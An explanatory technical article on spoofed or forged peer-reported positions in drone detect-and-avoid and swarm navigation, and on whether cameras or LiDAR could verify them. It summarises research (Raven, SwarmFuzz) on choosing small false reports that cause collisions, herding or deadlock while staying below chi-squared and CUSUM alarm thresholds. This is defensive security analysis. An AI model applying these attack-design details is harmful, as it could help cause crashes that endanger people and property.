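# Can cameras and LiDAR verify the positions that other robots report? Adversarial perturbations and vision-based detect-and-avoid

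## What is detect-and-avoid, and where do peer-reported positions come from?

Detect-and-avoid is the set of functions an uncrewed aircraft uses to detect other traffic and keep clear of it. In a crewed aircraft, the pilot does this by looking out of the window. For most small drones, an operator on the ground does it by watching the drone and the sky around it, which works only while the drone is in sight. Parcel delivery, crop surveys and police work often require flights beyond the operator's sight, so sensors, radio receivers and software have to do the job instead. Robots moving in a group have the same task at closer range, because they must avoid each other.

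Much of the information for detect-and-avoid comes from the other traffic. An aircraft or robot works out its own position, usually from GNSS (satellite positioning such as GPS), and sends it to its neighbours by radio. These peer-reported positions are easy to receive and are available in cloud and darkness, but they can be false. The sender may lie, an outsider may forge the message, or counterfeit satellite signals may make the sender's GNSS receiver compute the wrong position. A manoeuvre based on a false report can end in a collision. The obvious remedy is for a neighbour to compare the reported position with what its own camera or LiDAR (a laser range scanner) observes. However, many studies have caused recognition software to err with small, deliberately chosen changes to an image. Whether such changes would defeat this check depends a good deal on how the parts of a detect-and-avoid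 system fit together.

Collisions have been rare so far. According to GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, federal investigators opened 37 drone cases in the United States between 2006 and late 2024, and five of them were mid-air collisions with crewed aircraft. But the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, expected the commercial fleet to pass one million drones by the end of 2025.

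### One encounter, step by step

Suppose two delivery drones, A and B, fly towards each other at the same height, on parallel tracks 10 metres apart. The distance between them is 600 metres, and each flies at 15 metres per second. The gap closes at 30 metres per second, so A has 20 seconds before they pass each other.

Drone A's camera takes several pictures a second. A detector, a program trained on labelled pictures, searches each one and marks the small patch of pixels that looks like a drone. A single patch doesn't show which way drone B is flying, so a tracker links the patches from successive pictures into a path and estimates B's position and velocity. The tracker also continues the path when the detector misses B for a picture or two, and it can combine the camera's output with radar returns or with the positions that B broadcasts.

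Conflict prediction then extends both flights forward. Let r be B's position relative to A, and v its velocity relative to A. If neither drone changes velocity, they come closest after a time t* = −(r · v)/(v · v), at a distance of |r + t*v|. Here that gives 20 seconds and 10 metres. That is too close, so the last stage, the avoidance logic, picks a manoeuvre such as a climb or a turn. Any errors in r and v carry over into this result. If B's track were wrongly placed 100 metres to the side, A would predict no conflict and fly on.

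In *AVOIDDS*, Smyers, Katz and colleagues (2023) at Stanford built this chain in simulation for larger aircraft. They trained a detector on images from a set of 72,000 computer-generated pictures with varied weather, light and scenery. They then ran it through simulated encounters and counted near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet (about 150 metres) horizontally and 100 feet (30 metres) vertically at the same moment. The detector uses the camera image only to establish that an intruder is in view, and the system then queries the intruder for its location.

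In a closely related system, Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, gave the avoidance logic only five numbers from the perception stage: whether an intruder is present, its relative altitude, how fast that altitude is changing, the previous command, and the time left until the two aircraft lose their horizontal separation. If the detector misses the intruder, the first number is set to "absent" and the logic does not try to avoid it. Designing the image model around the errors most likely to end in a collision, instead of treating all errors alike, reduced collision risk by up to 37 per cent against a baseline. So a detector's error rate on a set of pictures is not enough to determine how safe the flight is.

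### Traffic that announces itself, and traffic that does not

Regulators call an aircraft cooperative if it broadcasts its position. Otherwise it is non-cooperative, and a person or a sensor has to spot it.

Crewed aircraft broadcast their positions by automatic dependent surveillance–broadcast (ADS-B), called "dependent" because it relies on the aircraft's own navigation equipment. An ADS-B Out transmitter sends an identifying code with the aircraft's GPS position, altitude, velocity and related data at least once a second, and anyone in range with an ADS-B In receiver can pick it up. Radar updates a position only every 5 to 12 seconds. US rules generally require ADS-B Out in specified parts of controlled airspace. Gliders, balloons, crop dusters and some helicopters may fly without it elsewhere, and the FAA can authorise sensitive government flights to switch it off.

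The FAA's ordinary rules for small drones, Part 107, forbid them to transmit ADS-B Out without special authorisation, partly because so many drones could saturate the frequencies. A drone can pick up a helicopter's ADS-B signal, but two drones ordinarily cannot detect each other this way.

Drones do send Remote ID, a kind of electronic number plate that nearby receivers can read over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. US rules require it of most drones that need registration. The message contains an identifier, the drone's position, altitude and velocity, the time, and the location of the operator or take-off point. Its main use is to help police find the operator. FAA officials told GAO that Remote ID was never meant to help crewed aircraft detect drones. A study described in the same report found that its range was inconsistent. One beacon gave a pilot enough warning to avoid the drone, but another that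 also met the FAA's standards reached only a fraction as far.

The designers of a swarm choose the format of the messages its robots exchange, and no aviation rule prescribes one. A typical message contains the sender's identifier, a time stamp, a position and a velocity, and often the path the sender intends to follow. Each robot sends these messages several times a second over a local radio network. The robots rely on the reported values to keep their spacing and avoid colliding with each other.

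ADS-B and Remote ID messages do not ordinarily carry authentication, which is cryptographic proof of who sent them. GAO mentions a Department of Transportation project that listed the lack of encryption as one of ADS-B's limitations because of privacy concerns. Encryption hides a message's contents but does not by itself show who sent it. Swarm designers can add authentication, but a valid signature does not prove that the signed position is true.

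American drone operators rely heavily on the positions that other aircraft broadcast. By December 2025 the FAA had approved more than 1,000 waivers for flights beyond the operator's sight, most of which use ADS-B In to detect other aircraft. Pilots' groups would prefer to pair ADS-B with a second sensor, such as a camera, a microphone array or a ground radar. FAA officials told GAO that these other sensors would still work if someone jammed or spoofed GPS. That supports having a backup, but a sensor that can find traffic on its own can't necessarily confirm or refute a particular reported position. Drone companies object to the added weight, and researchers told GAO that cameras and microphones may be less effective than ADS-B. By one account, cameras have trouble telling aircraft from birds.

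### What the sensors measure and what the software makes of it

Each pixel in a camera image records the colour and brightness of light arriving from one direction, so a drone's position in the image gives its bearing quite precisely. A single image alone doesn't give the distance, because a small drone nearby and a large aircraft far away can fill the same pixels. Software has to infer distance from the object's known size, from a second camera mounted some distance from the first, or from how the object shifts in the image as the camera moves.

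A LiDAR measures distance directly by sending out short laser pulses and timing their echoes. Light travels 300 metres in a microsecond, so an echo that returns after 0.4 microseconds has travelled 120 metres out and back, and the object is 60 metres away. Many thousands of pulses in different directions produce a point cloud, which is a three-dimensional set of points. A small, distant drone may account for only a handful of them.

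At any given moment, a camera or LiDAR sensor can observe only what is within its field of view and not hidden behind other objects. In its applicant form *Detect and Avoid Equipment and Systems* (2025), the FAA treats LiDAR and vision-based cameras as directional sensors with limited coverage and asks which way each one points. Several cameras together can cover the full 360 degrees, but they add weight and require more computing.

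A learned model does the recognising. An image classifier takes a whole picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, say 0.91 for "drone", 0.07 for "bird" and 0.02 for "aeroplane", but no location. An object detector returns a list of boxes around parts of the picture, each with a class and a confidence. The confidence is usually a number between 0 and 1 that ranks the model's answers from weakest to strongest. It is not a measured probability, although people often read it as one. The designer sets a threshold, perhaps 0.5, and the system discards every box with a lower confidence. A visual check needs output like the detector's, because a class without a location cannot confirm or contradict a reported position.

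A missed detection is a real object for which no box passes the threshold. A false detection is a box that does not contain the kind of object on its label, such as a gull labelled as a drone. Lowering the threshold reduces missed detections but increases false ones. Engineers measure these errors with recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds, and precision, the share of its boxes that are correct. If 100 drones appear in a set of test pictures and the detector returns 95 boxes, 90 of them correct, recall is 90 per cent and precision about 95 per cent. Recall on a test set is also the usual estimate of detection probability, the chance that the sensor and its software register an object that is present. This estimate can be too high if the test pictures are clearer, or the aircraft in them closer, than those met in flight.

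### The rules in late 2026

The United States still has no standing rule for routine flight beyond the operator's visual line of sight (BVLOS). Operators apply for a waiver or exemption and explain, case by case, how they will detect and avoid other aircraft. In August 2025 the FAA proposed to replace this process with new regulations, Part 108. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, the proposal would allow flights at or below 400 feet (about 120 metres) by drones of up to 1,320 pounds (600 kilograms). It would require drones to use Remote ID, avoid cooperating aircraft automatically, and yield to every crewed aircraft that broadcasts by ADS-B.

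The proposal would give less protection to aircraft that do not broadcast their positions. As summarised in FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), it would require drones to detect these aircraft only in Class B and C airspace, which surrounds the busier airports, and over the most densely populated areas. Elsewhere, a drone would have the right of way over a crewed aircraft that is not broadcasting, unless that aircraft was taking off or landing. Under the rules as summarised, a drone could comply over much of the country with a radio receiver and no camera.

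More than half of the roughly 3,100 public comments dealt with right of way, and in January 2026 the FAA reopened the matter for two weeks with seven questions about broadcasting devices, including whether a device can warn its user of a malfunction. None of the questions concerned how a receiver could tell a true broadcast from a false one. The proposal would require manufacturers to protect drones from intentional electronic interference and operators to adopt cybersecurity policies, but those duties apply to each party's own equipment.

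The FAA missed Congress's deadline of 7 December 2026 for the final rule, according to *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026). On 8 December the text was still with the White House office that reviews regulations, where it had been since 10 July. The pilots' association AOPA wants the final version to require drones to detect all aircraft, including those that don't broadcast their positions.

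Industry standards largely determine how well a detect-and-avoid system must perform. The most relevant one for small drones is ASTM's F3442, *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2025). It covers encounters with crewed aircraft, whether or not those aircraft broadcast their positions, for drones up to 25 feet (8 metres) across that fly below 100 knots in lower-risk airspace. It sets performance thresholds but does not require a particular sensor. A common measure of performance is the risk ratio, which is the probability of a near-collision with the system divided by the probability without it. A ratio of 0.1 means the system removes nine-tenths of the risk. For encounters between two drones, F3442 defines a metric but leaves the thresholds to future work. ASTM began revising F3442 in July 2025. It has also started work on a separate standard for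 systems that rely on broadcasts, *New Specification for Cooperative Detect and Avoid System Requirements*, which is meant to account for weaknesses such as signal delay.

DO-365, a standard from the standards organisation RTCA, initially covered larger drones. According to RTCA's *Terms of Reference* (2026), the first phase addressed flights to and from the high-altitude airspace that airliners use, and later work added more low-level flight, take-off and landing. The FAA incorporated version DO-365C Change 1 into its equipment standard TSO-C211a, which took effect on 26 February 2026 (Unmanned Airspace, *FAA releases TSOs for detect and avoid and air-to-air radar systems*). RTCA planned to publish the next version, DO-365D, in December 2026, and its June progress report listed it as still in progress (RTCA, 2026).

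These documents thus regulate the meeting of drones A and B least. However, RTCA issued a standard in December 2022 for a collision-avoidance system that manoeuvres using data exchanged between vehicles, and in 2023 the FAA asked for comments on which radio link small drones should use for it. FAA officials have since told GAO that they have no long-term plan for such links and that industry must work out what it needs. In its plans for the whole airspace, with first capabilities due around 2035, the FAA nonetheless assumes that every user will share its position electronically.

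## What can a false position report do to a group of robots?

A robot that receives a false report may swerve to avoid a robot that isn't there, or fly into a neighbour whose reported position is wrong. Other robots then react to the swerve, so one wrong position can disturb a whole group. In *Automated Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Multi-Robot Navigation Systems*, Yeke, Pant and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest false reports that do the most damage. They consider reports from an insider, a forged broadcast, and an honest robot with a spoofed GNSS receiver.

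### Where false reports come from

An insider is an attacker who controls a legitimate member of the group and holds its keys. The insider can make that robot send false coordinates with a valid signature. The risk grows when drones from different owners cooperate over a shared network.

An outsider can forge Remote ID messages because they lack authentication, which *TBRD* (2025) proposes to add. ADS-B is also open to attack, according to *Security of ADS-B and Remote ID Systems* (2026), a review from the University of North Dakota. A forger can shift the reported position of a real drone or invent a ghost, a reported robot that does not exist. However, forged Remote ID matters for collision avoidance only if the receiving drone uses it to steer.

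Phantom traffic has already disrupted crewed aviation. On 1 March 2025, aircraft approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington received collision alerts over three hours. According to a congressional letter cited in *Unknown Target* (Longo, Ratto and colleagues, 2026), the alerts included ten commands to manoeuvre, and three landings were abandoned. The tower knew of no traffic there, and several pilots reported seeing nothing. Longo and colleagues argue that the data fit a deliberate attack with a ghost aircraft, but according to the letter, the FAA attributed the interference to counter-drone equipment that the Secret Service was using near the approach path. The alerts came from TCAS, the airliners' last-resort collision-avoidance system, which measures range from the timing of radio replies, so the incident did not involve a false peer-reported position. Pilots could look for the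 traffic themselves, but the rules still required them to follow the alerts.

An aircraft with an honest operator still reports a false position when someone spoofs its GNSS receiver. In *Global Incidents of Aviation Spoofing in 2024-2025*, Lo, Liu and colleagues found many airliners doing this near conflict zones. On 9 March 2025, a Qatar Airways Airbus A350 near Kaliningrad reported flying three-quarters of a circle and then straight north. Over Myanmar, where the spoofing began around August 2024, airliners reported circles only 60 to 400 metres across, which suggests that the intended targets were small drones. Lo and colleagues identify these cases partly by looking for jumps in position that no airliner could fly, so an attacker who wants to stay hidden will avoid such jumps.

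GNSS spoofing also changes the robot's actual path, because a drone that steers by GNSS will correct for the false position and drift off course. An insider's drone, or one whose messages an outsider forges, can keep flying normally. In each case, the neighbour's avoidance software receives a plausible message with the wrong coordinates.

### How a wrong position becomes a wrong turn

ORCA (optimal reciprocal collision avoidance) is a well-known method for robots that each plan their own movements. At every time step, a robot rules out the velocities that would soon bring it too close to a neighbour. It then takes the remaining velocity closest to the one it prefers.

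A simplified example shows the effect of a false report. Suppose drone V is flying straight towards its goal at 4 metres per second, and its centre must stay at least 4 metres from everything else. V can change its heading but not its speed. Drone T is hovering 20 metres ahead of V and 6 metres to the left of its path. V has room to pass, so it does not turn.

Now suppose a false report shifts T's reported position 5 metres to the right, so that T appears to be only 1 metre left of the line. V has to clear that point by 4 metres, so it must turn at least 9 degrees or so to the right. This short, unnecessary detour takes V about 3 metres off its line.

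If there is also a mast level with T, 5 metres to the right of V's line, V would still fly straight through the gap given a true report. The false report makes the gap appear only 6 metres wide, and V needs 8, so it has to go around one end. Going around the mast would take a turn of about 25 degrees to the right, while going around T's reported position takes only about 14 degrees to the left. V therefore turns left, towards T's true position, and passes 0.85 metres from T's centre, so the drones collide if each has a radius of half a metre.

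In this example the report stays false until the drones meet. A single false message can also change a robot's route if the robot is close to the point of choosing between two. With an update every half second, V would move about half a metre to the left before a true report arrived, and the best route from there may be different. ORCA is less crude than this version. It can slow a robot down and it divides the work of avoidance between the two robots, but it still starts from the positions it receives.

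### Raven: searching for the worst false report

Yeke and colleagues built a tool called Raven to find such moments automatically. They call the robot with the false position the target, and the robot that the attacker wants to influence the victim. Raven looks for five outcomes:

- **Herding:** the victim enters an area that the attacker has chosen and that it would not otherwise visit.
- **Deadlock:** the victim moves less than 0.1 metres in ten time steps, or 5 seconds.
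- **Navigation delay:** the victim fails to reach its goal within twice the normal time.
- **Robot–robot collision:** the victim hits another robot, other than the target.
- **Robot–obstacle collision:** the victim hits a fixed obstacle.

The researchers kept the target out of the collisions partly so that an attacker could use it again during the same mission.

For each outcome, Raven starts with a formula for safe behaviour, such as "the victim's distance from the obstacle is always greater than its radius". It simulates a mission with some false reports and measures how close the mission came to violating the formula. Then it adjusts the timing and size of the shifts in reported position and tries again. The shifts must stay within normal GNSS error (the researchers give 5 metres as an example) and be small enough that the target could have covered the distance at its top speed.

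The researchers attacked ORCA and a newer method, GLAS. *GLAS* (Rivière, Hönig and colleagues, 2020) trains a neural network to imitate a planner that has the whole map, though the network receives only what each robot can observe nearby. The final command is u = απ + (1 − α)b, where π is the network's suggestion, b comes from a safety module that pushes the robot away from nearby objects, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. In the paper's tests, GLAS had a success rate 20 per cent higher than ORCA's. The paper also proves that the safety module prevents collisions under stated assumptions, but the proof assumes that the neighbours' relative positions are correct. If one of those positions is wrong, the module pushes the robot away from the wrong place.

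Yeke and colleagues ran Raven ten times for each outcome and each method, with five false messages per attack. Raven found a working attack every time except once, when a search for a herding attack on GLAS ran out of time. None of the five outcomes occurred in the runs without an attack. A single false message was enough to cause any of the outcomes against ORCA. Against GLAS, either kind of collision needed one message, while herding, deadlock or delay needed three. A search typically took a few seconds for ORCA and between two and ten minutes for GLAS.

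Random false reports under the same limits did much less harm. They never produced herding, deadlock or delay, and they caused collisions in 0, 10 and 20 per cent of runs with one, five and ten messages. Raven succeeded in 100 per cent of runs with each number of messages, though that figure can't hold for every attack on GLAS, since some of them needed three messages. So the danger comes from well-chosen errors, and ordinary GNSS errors of this size would seldom cause trouble.

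These success rates measure how often a search finds an attack when the attacker knows the avoidance algorithm and every robot's start and goal. Small errors in timing or position made some attacks fail. One deadlock attack, planned for 6 seconds into the mission, worked in three of five trials with timing errors of up to 2 seconds. It failed when the message came late, because the robots had already passed the obstacle. A delay attack also worked in three of five trials when the false position was off by up to a metre. In a group of three robots, four of the six possible pairings of target and victim gave a successful delay attack. The attack took five messages when the target and victim were adjacent and ten when another robot was between them.

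The tests with timing and position errors ran in a simple Python simulator. Yeke and colleagues also used Gazebo, a more realistic physics simulator, with a separate copy of the open-source autopilot PX4 for each drone. In Gazebo, one false message made a drone veer into the area the attacker had chosen. They also flew three Crazyflie quadrotors, which are small research drones, in a room 6 metres square. An insider's false data made the victim take the longer way around an obstacle. The effect therefore also occurs on real aircraft, but this was one indoor demonstration that used positions from a motion-capture system, and the researchers did not spoof real GNSS signals.

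The researchers trace the failures to five design flaws. ORCA reacts strongly to each message and can change a robot's velocity abruptly, so an attack can work with one message. Both ORCA and GLAS rely on accurate communication and measurements. Both also plan only a short way ahead, because longer plans take more computing time, so a turn that looks good now can lead to a dead end. GLAS may have learned from too narrow a range of situations. When the researchers raised the robots' radius from 0.15 to 0.5, the robots crashed into each other. Finally, ORCA guarantees safety only while at least one safe velocity exists. If false reports rule out every option, it takes the least dangerous one, which can still end in a crash, while a robot that stops instead may never get moving again.

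### Why anomaly detectors miss small errors

A common defence is to predict from earlier data where a neighbouring robot should be now, then compare that prediction with the position it reports. The difference is called the residual. In *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, Murguia and Ruths (2017) analyse two standard ways of testing the residual.

The chi-squared detector tests each report separately. For a single coordinate, it computes z = (r/σ)², where r is the residual and σ its normal spread, and raises an alarm if z is above a threshold. The CUSUM (cumulative sum) detector keeps a running total, S_k = max(0, S_{k−1} + z_k − b), and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold τ. In normal operation z averages 1, so the designer sets b above 1 to keep ordinary noise from building up.

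Suppose σ is 2 metres and the chi-squared threshold is 9, so residuals of up to 6 metres pass. If there is no other error at that moment, a false shift of 5 metres gives z = 6.25 and raises no alarm. To catch it, the designer would have to lower the threshold to 6.25. If the noise is normally distributed, about one genuine report in 80 would then set off the alarm. At five reports a second, that is a false alarm about every 16 seconds for each neighbour.

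CUSUM is better at catching errors that persist. With b = 2 and τ = 10, each 5-metre shift adds 4.25 to the total, so three in a row raise an alarm. But each honest report lowers the total by about 1 on average. An attacker can therefore stay below the threshold by spacing out the false reports, and Raven's attacks need only a few.

Murguia and Ruths call an attack that never sets off the detector a zero-alarm attack. *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017) recommends using it as a benchmark for the damage an undetected attacker can do, assuming the attacker can read the true measurements and tailor the false ones to them. Detectors are still useful against such an attacker because they limit how large the error can be, but in a group of robots even a small error may be enough to cause harm.

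In Raven's results for a delay attack with 20 false GNSS readings, neither the CUSUM nor the chi-squared detector raised an alarm at PX4's normal threshold. Yeke and colleagues then lowered the thresholds to get the best balance between catching attacks and avoiding false alarms. With the lower thresholds, CUSUM caught 89 per cent of the false readings, but it also flagged 19 per cent of the genuine ones, and only 39 per cent of its alarms were correct. The chi-squared detector caught 47 per cent of the false readings, and 24 per cent of its alarms were correct.

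Robots that checked their neighbours' messages did worse at catching false data from an insider or a forged Remote ID broadcast. The chi-squared detector caught 41 per cent and CUSUM caught 20 per cent. The researchers say reliable detectors on drones typically keep false alarms below 1 per cent.

### Swarms that keep formation

Robots that fly in formation are also vulnerable to false positions because their control software pulls them together as well as pushing them apart. Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2023), in *SwarmFuzz*, demonstrated this in simulation by spoofing the GPS of one drone by 5 or 10 metres. When that drone appears to drift away from a neighbour, the software moves the neighbour after it to restore the formation, and the neighbour can hit an obstacle that it would otherwise have avoided.

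SwarmFuzz is a fuzzer, a program that tries many inputs in search of a failure. It picks the drones with the most influence on others, then searches for a start time and duration of spoofing that will cause a crash. Yao and colleagues ran 100 missions for each combination of swarm size and spoofing distance, using the Vicsek control algorithm. SwarmFuzz found a crash in 21 per cent of missions with five drones and 5 metres of spoofing, and in 74 per cent with fifteen drones and 10 metres. The average was 48.8 per cent. With five drones and 10 metres, it succeeded in 49 per cent of missions, while a random search succeeded in 8 per cent. Success depended heavily on how close the drones would normally pass to the obstacle. In five-drone missions where a drone would pass within 3 metres of it, 5 metres of spoofing always led to a crash.

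The original method found nothing when its developers tried it on a second algorithm, Olfati-Saber. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2026) therefore introduced a new version, SwarmFuzzBinary, which compares a mission without spoofing to one with spoofing throughout. If the victim passes the obstacle on the left in one mission and on the right in the other, some intermediate duration of spoofing should cause a collision, and the program searches for it by repeatedly halving the range. Its average success rate was 60.2 per cent for Vicsek and 86.5 per cent for Olfati-Saber.

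| Swarm size | Vicsek, 5 m | Vicsek, 10 m | Olfati-Saber, 5 m | Olfati-Saber, 10 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 drones | 28% | 49% | 61% | 75% |
| 10 drones | 42% | 65% | 87% | 99% |
| 15 drones | 83% | 94% | 97% | 100% |

Larger swarms are denser and leave less room for error. In the Olfati-Saber missions, the spoofing lasted only 1.15 seconds on average, and the drones that collided were two neighbours of the spoofed one. The count of successful attacks also includes missions in which a drone stopped making progress. All the missions were simulated without wind or other environmental noise, and the attacker knew the swarm's route and the obstacle's location.

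SwarmFuzz's percentages are not directly comparable with Raven's. When Yeke and colleagues ran SwarmFuzz against ORCA and GLAS, it found no collisions. SwarmFuzz was designed for swarms that keep formation, and shifts positions only sideways and by a constant amount.

According to Yao and colleagues, most defences against GPS spoofing ignore errors below 10 metres, because normal GPS error can be that large. Protocols that help a swarm agree on shared facts don't solve the problem either, because every member receives the same wrong position and agrees on it. In 2023 the researchers knew of no mainstream swarm system in which drones used other sensors to verify each other's locations.

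### Raven's remarks on cameras and LiDAR

Yeke and colleagues left visual verification out of their experiments because their threat model assumes that the robots have no cameras or other visual sensors to check incoming messages. To show that this is realistic, they analysed 32,190 PX4 flight logs and found vision sensors in use in only 0.8 per cent, or roughly 260. They suggest limited battery power as the reason. The logs come from a public website and aren't a random sample of drones, and a camera with no connection to the autopilot might not appear in them. Still, the figure makes it likely that few PX4 drones could currently carry out a visual check, though it doesn't show how well such a check would work.

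In their discussion, they accept that a camera or LiDAR could be one way to confirm the data a robot receives, but argue that an attacker could get around this check. Small adversarial noise can mislead image classifiers, they write, so "our attacks can be combined with adversarial noises to evade vision-based attack detection". Such noise is an adversarial perturbation, a small change to an input chosen to make a learned model give a wrong output.

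They cite two works in support. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. A road-sign classifier then gave the researchers' chosen wrong answer for every laboratory image and for 84.8 per cent of video frames from a moving vehicle. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, printed a pattern on a shirt to hide its wearer from person detectors. In tests with people and places not used to design the pattern, it worked 59 per cent of the time against one detector and 48 per cent against another. Neither experiment involved a drone, a LiDAR sensor or a reported position.

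Yeke and colleagues did not test their inference. None of their three testbeds used a camera or LiDAR to check a neighbour's reported position, and no experiment combined a false report with an altered image.

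## Which false positions can a camera or LiDAR notice at all?

A visual check would miss some false reports even if nobody tampered with the sensor. If a report places a drone 5 metres too far to one side, the drone may appear a hundred pixels from its predicted spot, but if the report places it 5 metres too far away, the image hardly differs from the prediction. If the same error affects every robot's position, including the receiver's own, the neighbours appear exactly where the receiver expects them.

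### The check, step by step

Suppose a message reports that a neighbour is at position p. The receiver first updates this position by adding the reported velocity multiplied by the message's age. For example, a neighbour flying at 15 metres per second moves 3 metres in the 0.2 seconds after it sends a message. The reported velocity may also be false, since it comes from the same message.

The receiver then converts the claim to its own frame. It estimates its own position q, usually from GNSS, and its heading and tilt from a compass and gyroscopes. The neighbour should be at x = R(p − q), where the matrix R converts map directions into camera directions. The components x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the neighbour's distances to the side of, below and ahead of the camera. The neighbour should appear f·x₁/x₃ pixels across and f·x₂/x₃ pixels down from the image centre, where f is the camera's focal length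 in pixels. If it is W metres wide, it should span f·W/x₃ pixels. For a LiDAR, the receiver predicts a direction and a distance.

The detector returns its boxes, and the receiver has to decide whether any of them is close enough to the prediction. It does this with a gate, the region around the claimed position within which an observation counts as agreeing with the claim. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which expresses an offset in multiples of the error expected in that direction. If z is the centre of a box and ẑ is the predicted point, then

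d² = (z − ẑ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − ẑ).

The matrix S combines the expected errors of the reported position, the receiver's own position and attitude, and the detector. If the horizontal and vertical errors are independent, d² is the horizontal offset divided by its standard error, squared, plus the same term for the vertical offset. With normally distributed errors, 99 per cent of honest reports give a d² below 9.21, so a designer might put the edge of the gate there. A box inside the gate counts as a hit, and a frame with no box inside it counts as a miss. Finally, the receiver adjusts its belief in the claim.

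*Demonstrating ViSafe* (Kapoor, Higgins and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Carnegie Mellon University that has most of the parts needed for such a check, although its purpose is to avoid other aircraft using cameras alone. ViSafe works in reverse, from the image to the map. It estimates an aircraft's distance from the image and combines that with the aircraft's direction to calculate a position relative to the drone. The equipment included an ADS-B receiver, but the researchers did not use it, so ViSafe never compared a reported position with an observed one.

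### How much a miss should count

Detectors sometimes miss real drones, so a single miss is weak evidence that a reported position is false. Bayes' rule gives how much each frame changes the odds that the report is true. Let P_D be the probability of a detection inside the gate when the robot is where it reports, and let P_F be the probability of one when it is not, perhaps because of a bird. A miss multiplies the odds by (1 − P_D)/(1 − P_F), and a hit multiplies them by P_D/P_F.

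Suppose the receiver starts with a belief of 0.95, or odds of 19 to 1, and P_F is 0.01. If P_D is 0.8, each miss multiplies the odds by 0.2/0.99, or about 0.2. Three misses reduce the odds to about 0.16 to 1, or a belief of 0.14. If P_D is only 0.2, each miss multiplies the odds by 0.81, and three misses still leave a belief of 0.91.

| Detection probability | Belief after 1 miss | After 3 misses | After 10 misses |
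|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.79 | 0.14 | below 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.69 |

These figures assume that the frames are independent, but successive video frames seldom are. If the detector misses a drone three times because the same tree is in the way, the three misses provide little more evidence than one.

The receiver also needs a realistic value for P_D. Suppose its software uses 0.8, but an honest neighbour is so small and distant that the true value is 0.2. The detector then has a 51 per cent chance, (1 − 0.2)³, of missing that neighbour three times in a row, and the receiver will reject a true report whenever this happens. It might then fly into a drone that had reported its position correctly. The software therefore has to adjust P_D for distance, background and weather. When the claimed position is outside the field of view, the frame contains no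 evidence about the claim, so the receiver should leave its belief unchanged.

A hit changes belief much more than a miss does. With P_D at 0.8, one hit multiplies the odds by 80, which raises belief from 0.14 back to 0.93. But the hit can come from the wrong object, such as another drone inside the gate, and it would then raise belief in a ghost just as much as in a real neighbour.

A ghost produces only misses, apart from such accidents. A real drone that reports a false position can also produce a detection outside the gate that matches no report. A miss together with such a detection is better evidence of a false report than a miss alone, although the detection could also come from an aircraft that does not broadcast.

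### Errors to the side and errors in distance

A drone 0.35 metres wide, about the size of a common camera drone, spans 1,000 × 0.35/50 = 7 pixels when it is 50 metres from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. If its reported position is 5 metres too far to one side, the point where it should appear in the image moves by 1,000 × 5/50 = 100 pixels, about fourteen times the drone's width. If the report instead places it 5 metres too far away, its predicted width is 6.4 pixels, less than one pixel narrower, and the predicted point doesn't move at all if the drone is in the middle of the image.

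The sideways error can still pass because the gate has to allow for ordinary measurement errors. Suppose each drone's GNSS position has a standard error of 2 metres to the side, and the receiver's heading has a standard error of 1 degree. At 50 metres, the two position errors come to 40 pixels each and the heading error to 17, or 59 pixels combined. The 100-pixel offset is then only 1.7 standard errors, d² is 2.9, and the false report passes easily. If the vertical errors are similar, the gate is a circle with a radius of 180 pixels, or 9 metres at that distance. It covers 11 per cent of a picture 1,280 pixels wide and 720 high, which is large enough for some other drone to appear inside it and produce a hit.

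Flying closer hardly helps, because the false shift and the GNSS errors grow in the image at the same rate. In the earlier example of drones V and T, a false report moved T's position 5 metres sideways at a distance of 20 metres. That is a 250-pixel offset for this camera, but d² would be only about 3. Averaging many frames also helps little, since GNSS errors change slowly. The example is somewhat pessimistic, because two nearby receivers share part of their error and the shared part cancels out. But Yeke and colleagues kept Raven's false reports within normal GNSS error, which a gate has to tolerate if it is to accept honest reports.

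If GNSS corrections reduce each position error to about 5 centimetres, most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the heading. d² for the same 100-pixel offset is then about 33, and the check catches it on the first detection. So for sideways errors, the limit is often the accuracy of the positions rather than the camera.

Errors in distance are harder to notice. *DroneDAR* (Peterson, Mayers and Han, 2026) trained a model to estimate a drone's distance from a single picture, using the drone's appearance and the size of its bounding box. The average error was 4.6 metres for drones within 100 feet (30 metres), 6.3 metres for those within 200 feet (61 metres), and 9.9 metres over the whole test set. A false shift of 5 metres would be indistinguishable from errors of that size. The model also had the advantage of hand-corrected boxes, and inaccurate boxes were one likely cause of its worst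 mistakes. On the other hand, the pictures come from *LRDDv3* (Peterson, Mayers and colleagues, 2026), where the true distances were calculated from the two drones' GPS logs, so some of the apparent error may come from GPS.

Kapoor and colleagues also found distance noisier than direction. When ViSafe used one Kalman filter, an estimator that weighs each new measurement against a prediction, for both, poor distance estimates made the angle estimates worse, so they gave each its own filter. *Vision-based Non-Cooperative Intruder Detect and Avoid using Deep Learning Techniques* (Dadkhah Tehrani, Weintraub and colleagues, 2026) leaves out distance. Its simulated system learns to choose a manoeuvre directly from the intruder's place in the image. That may be enough to avoid an aircraft, but it gives the receiver no distance to compare with a reported position.

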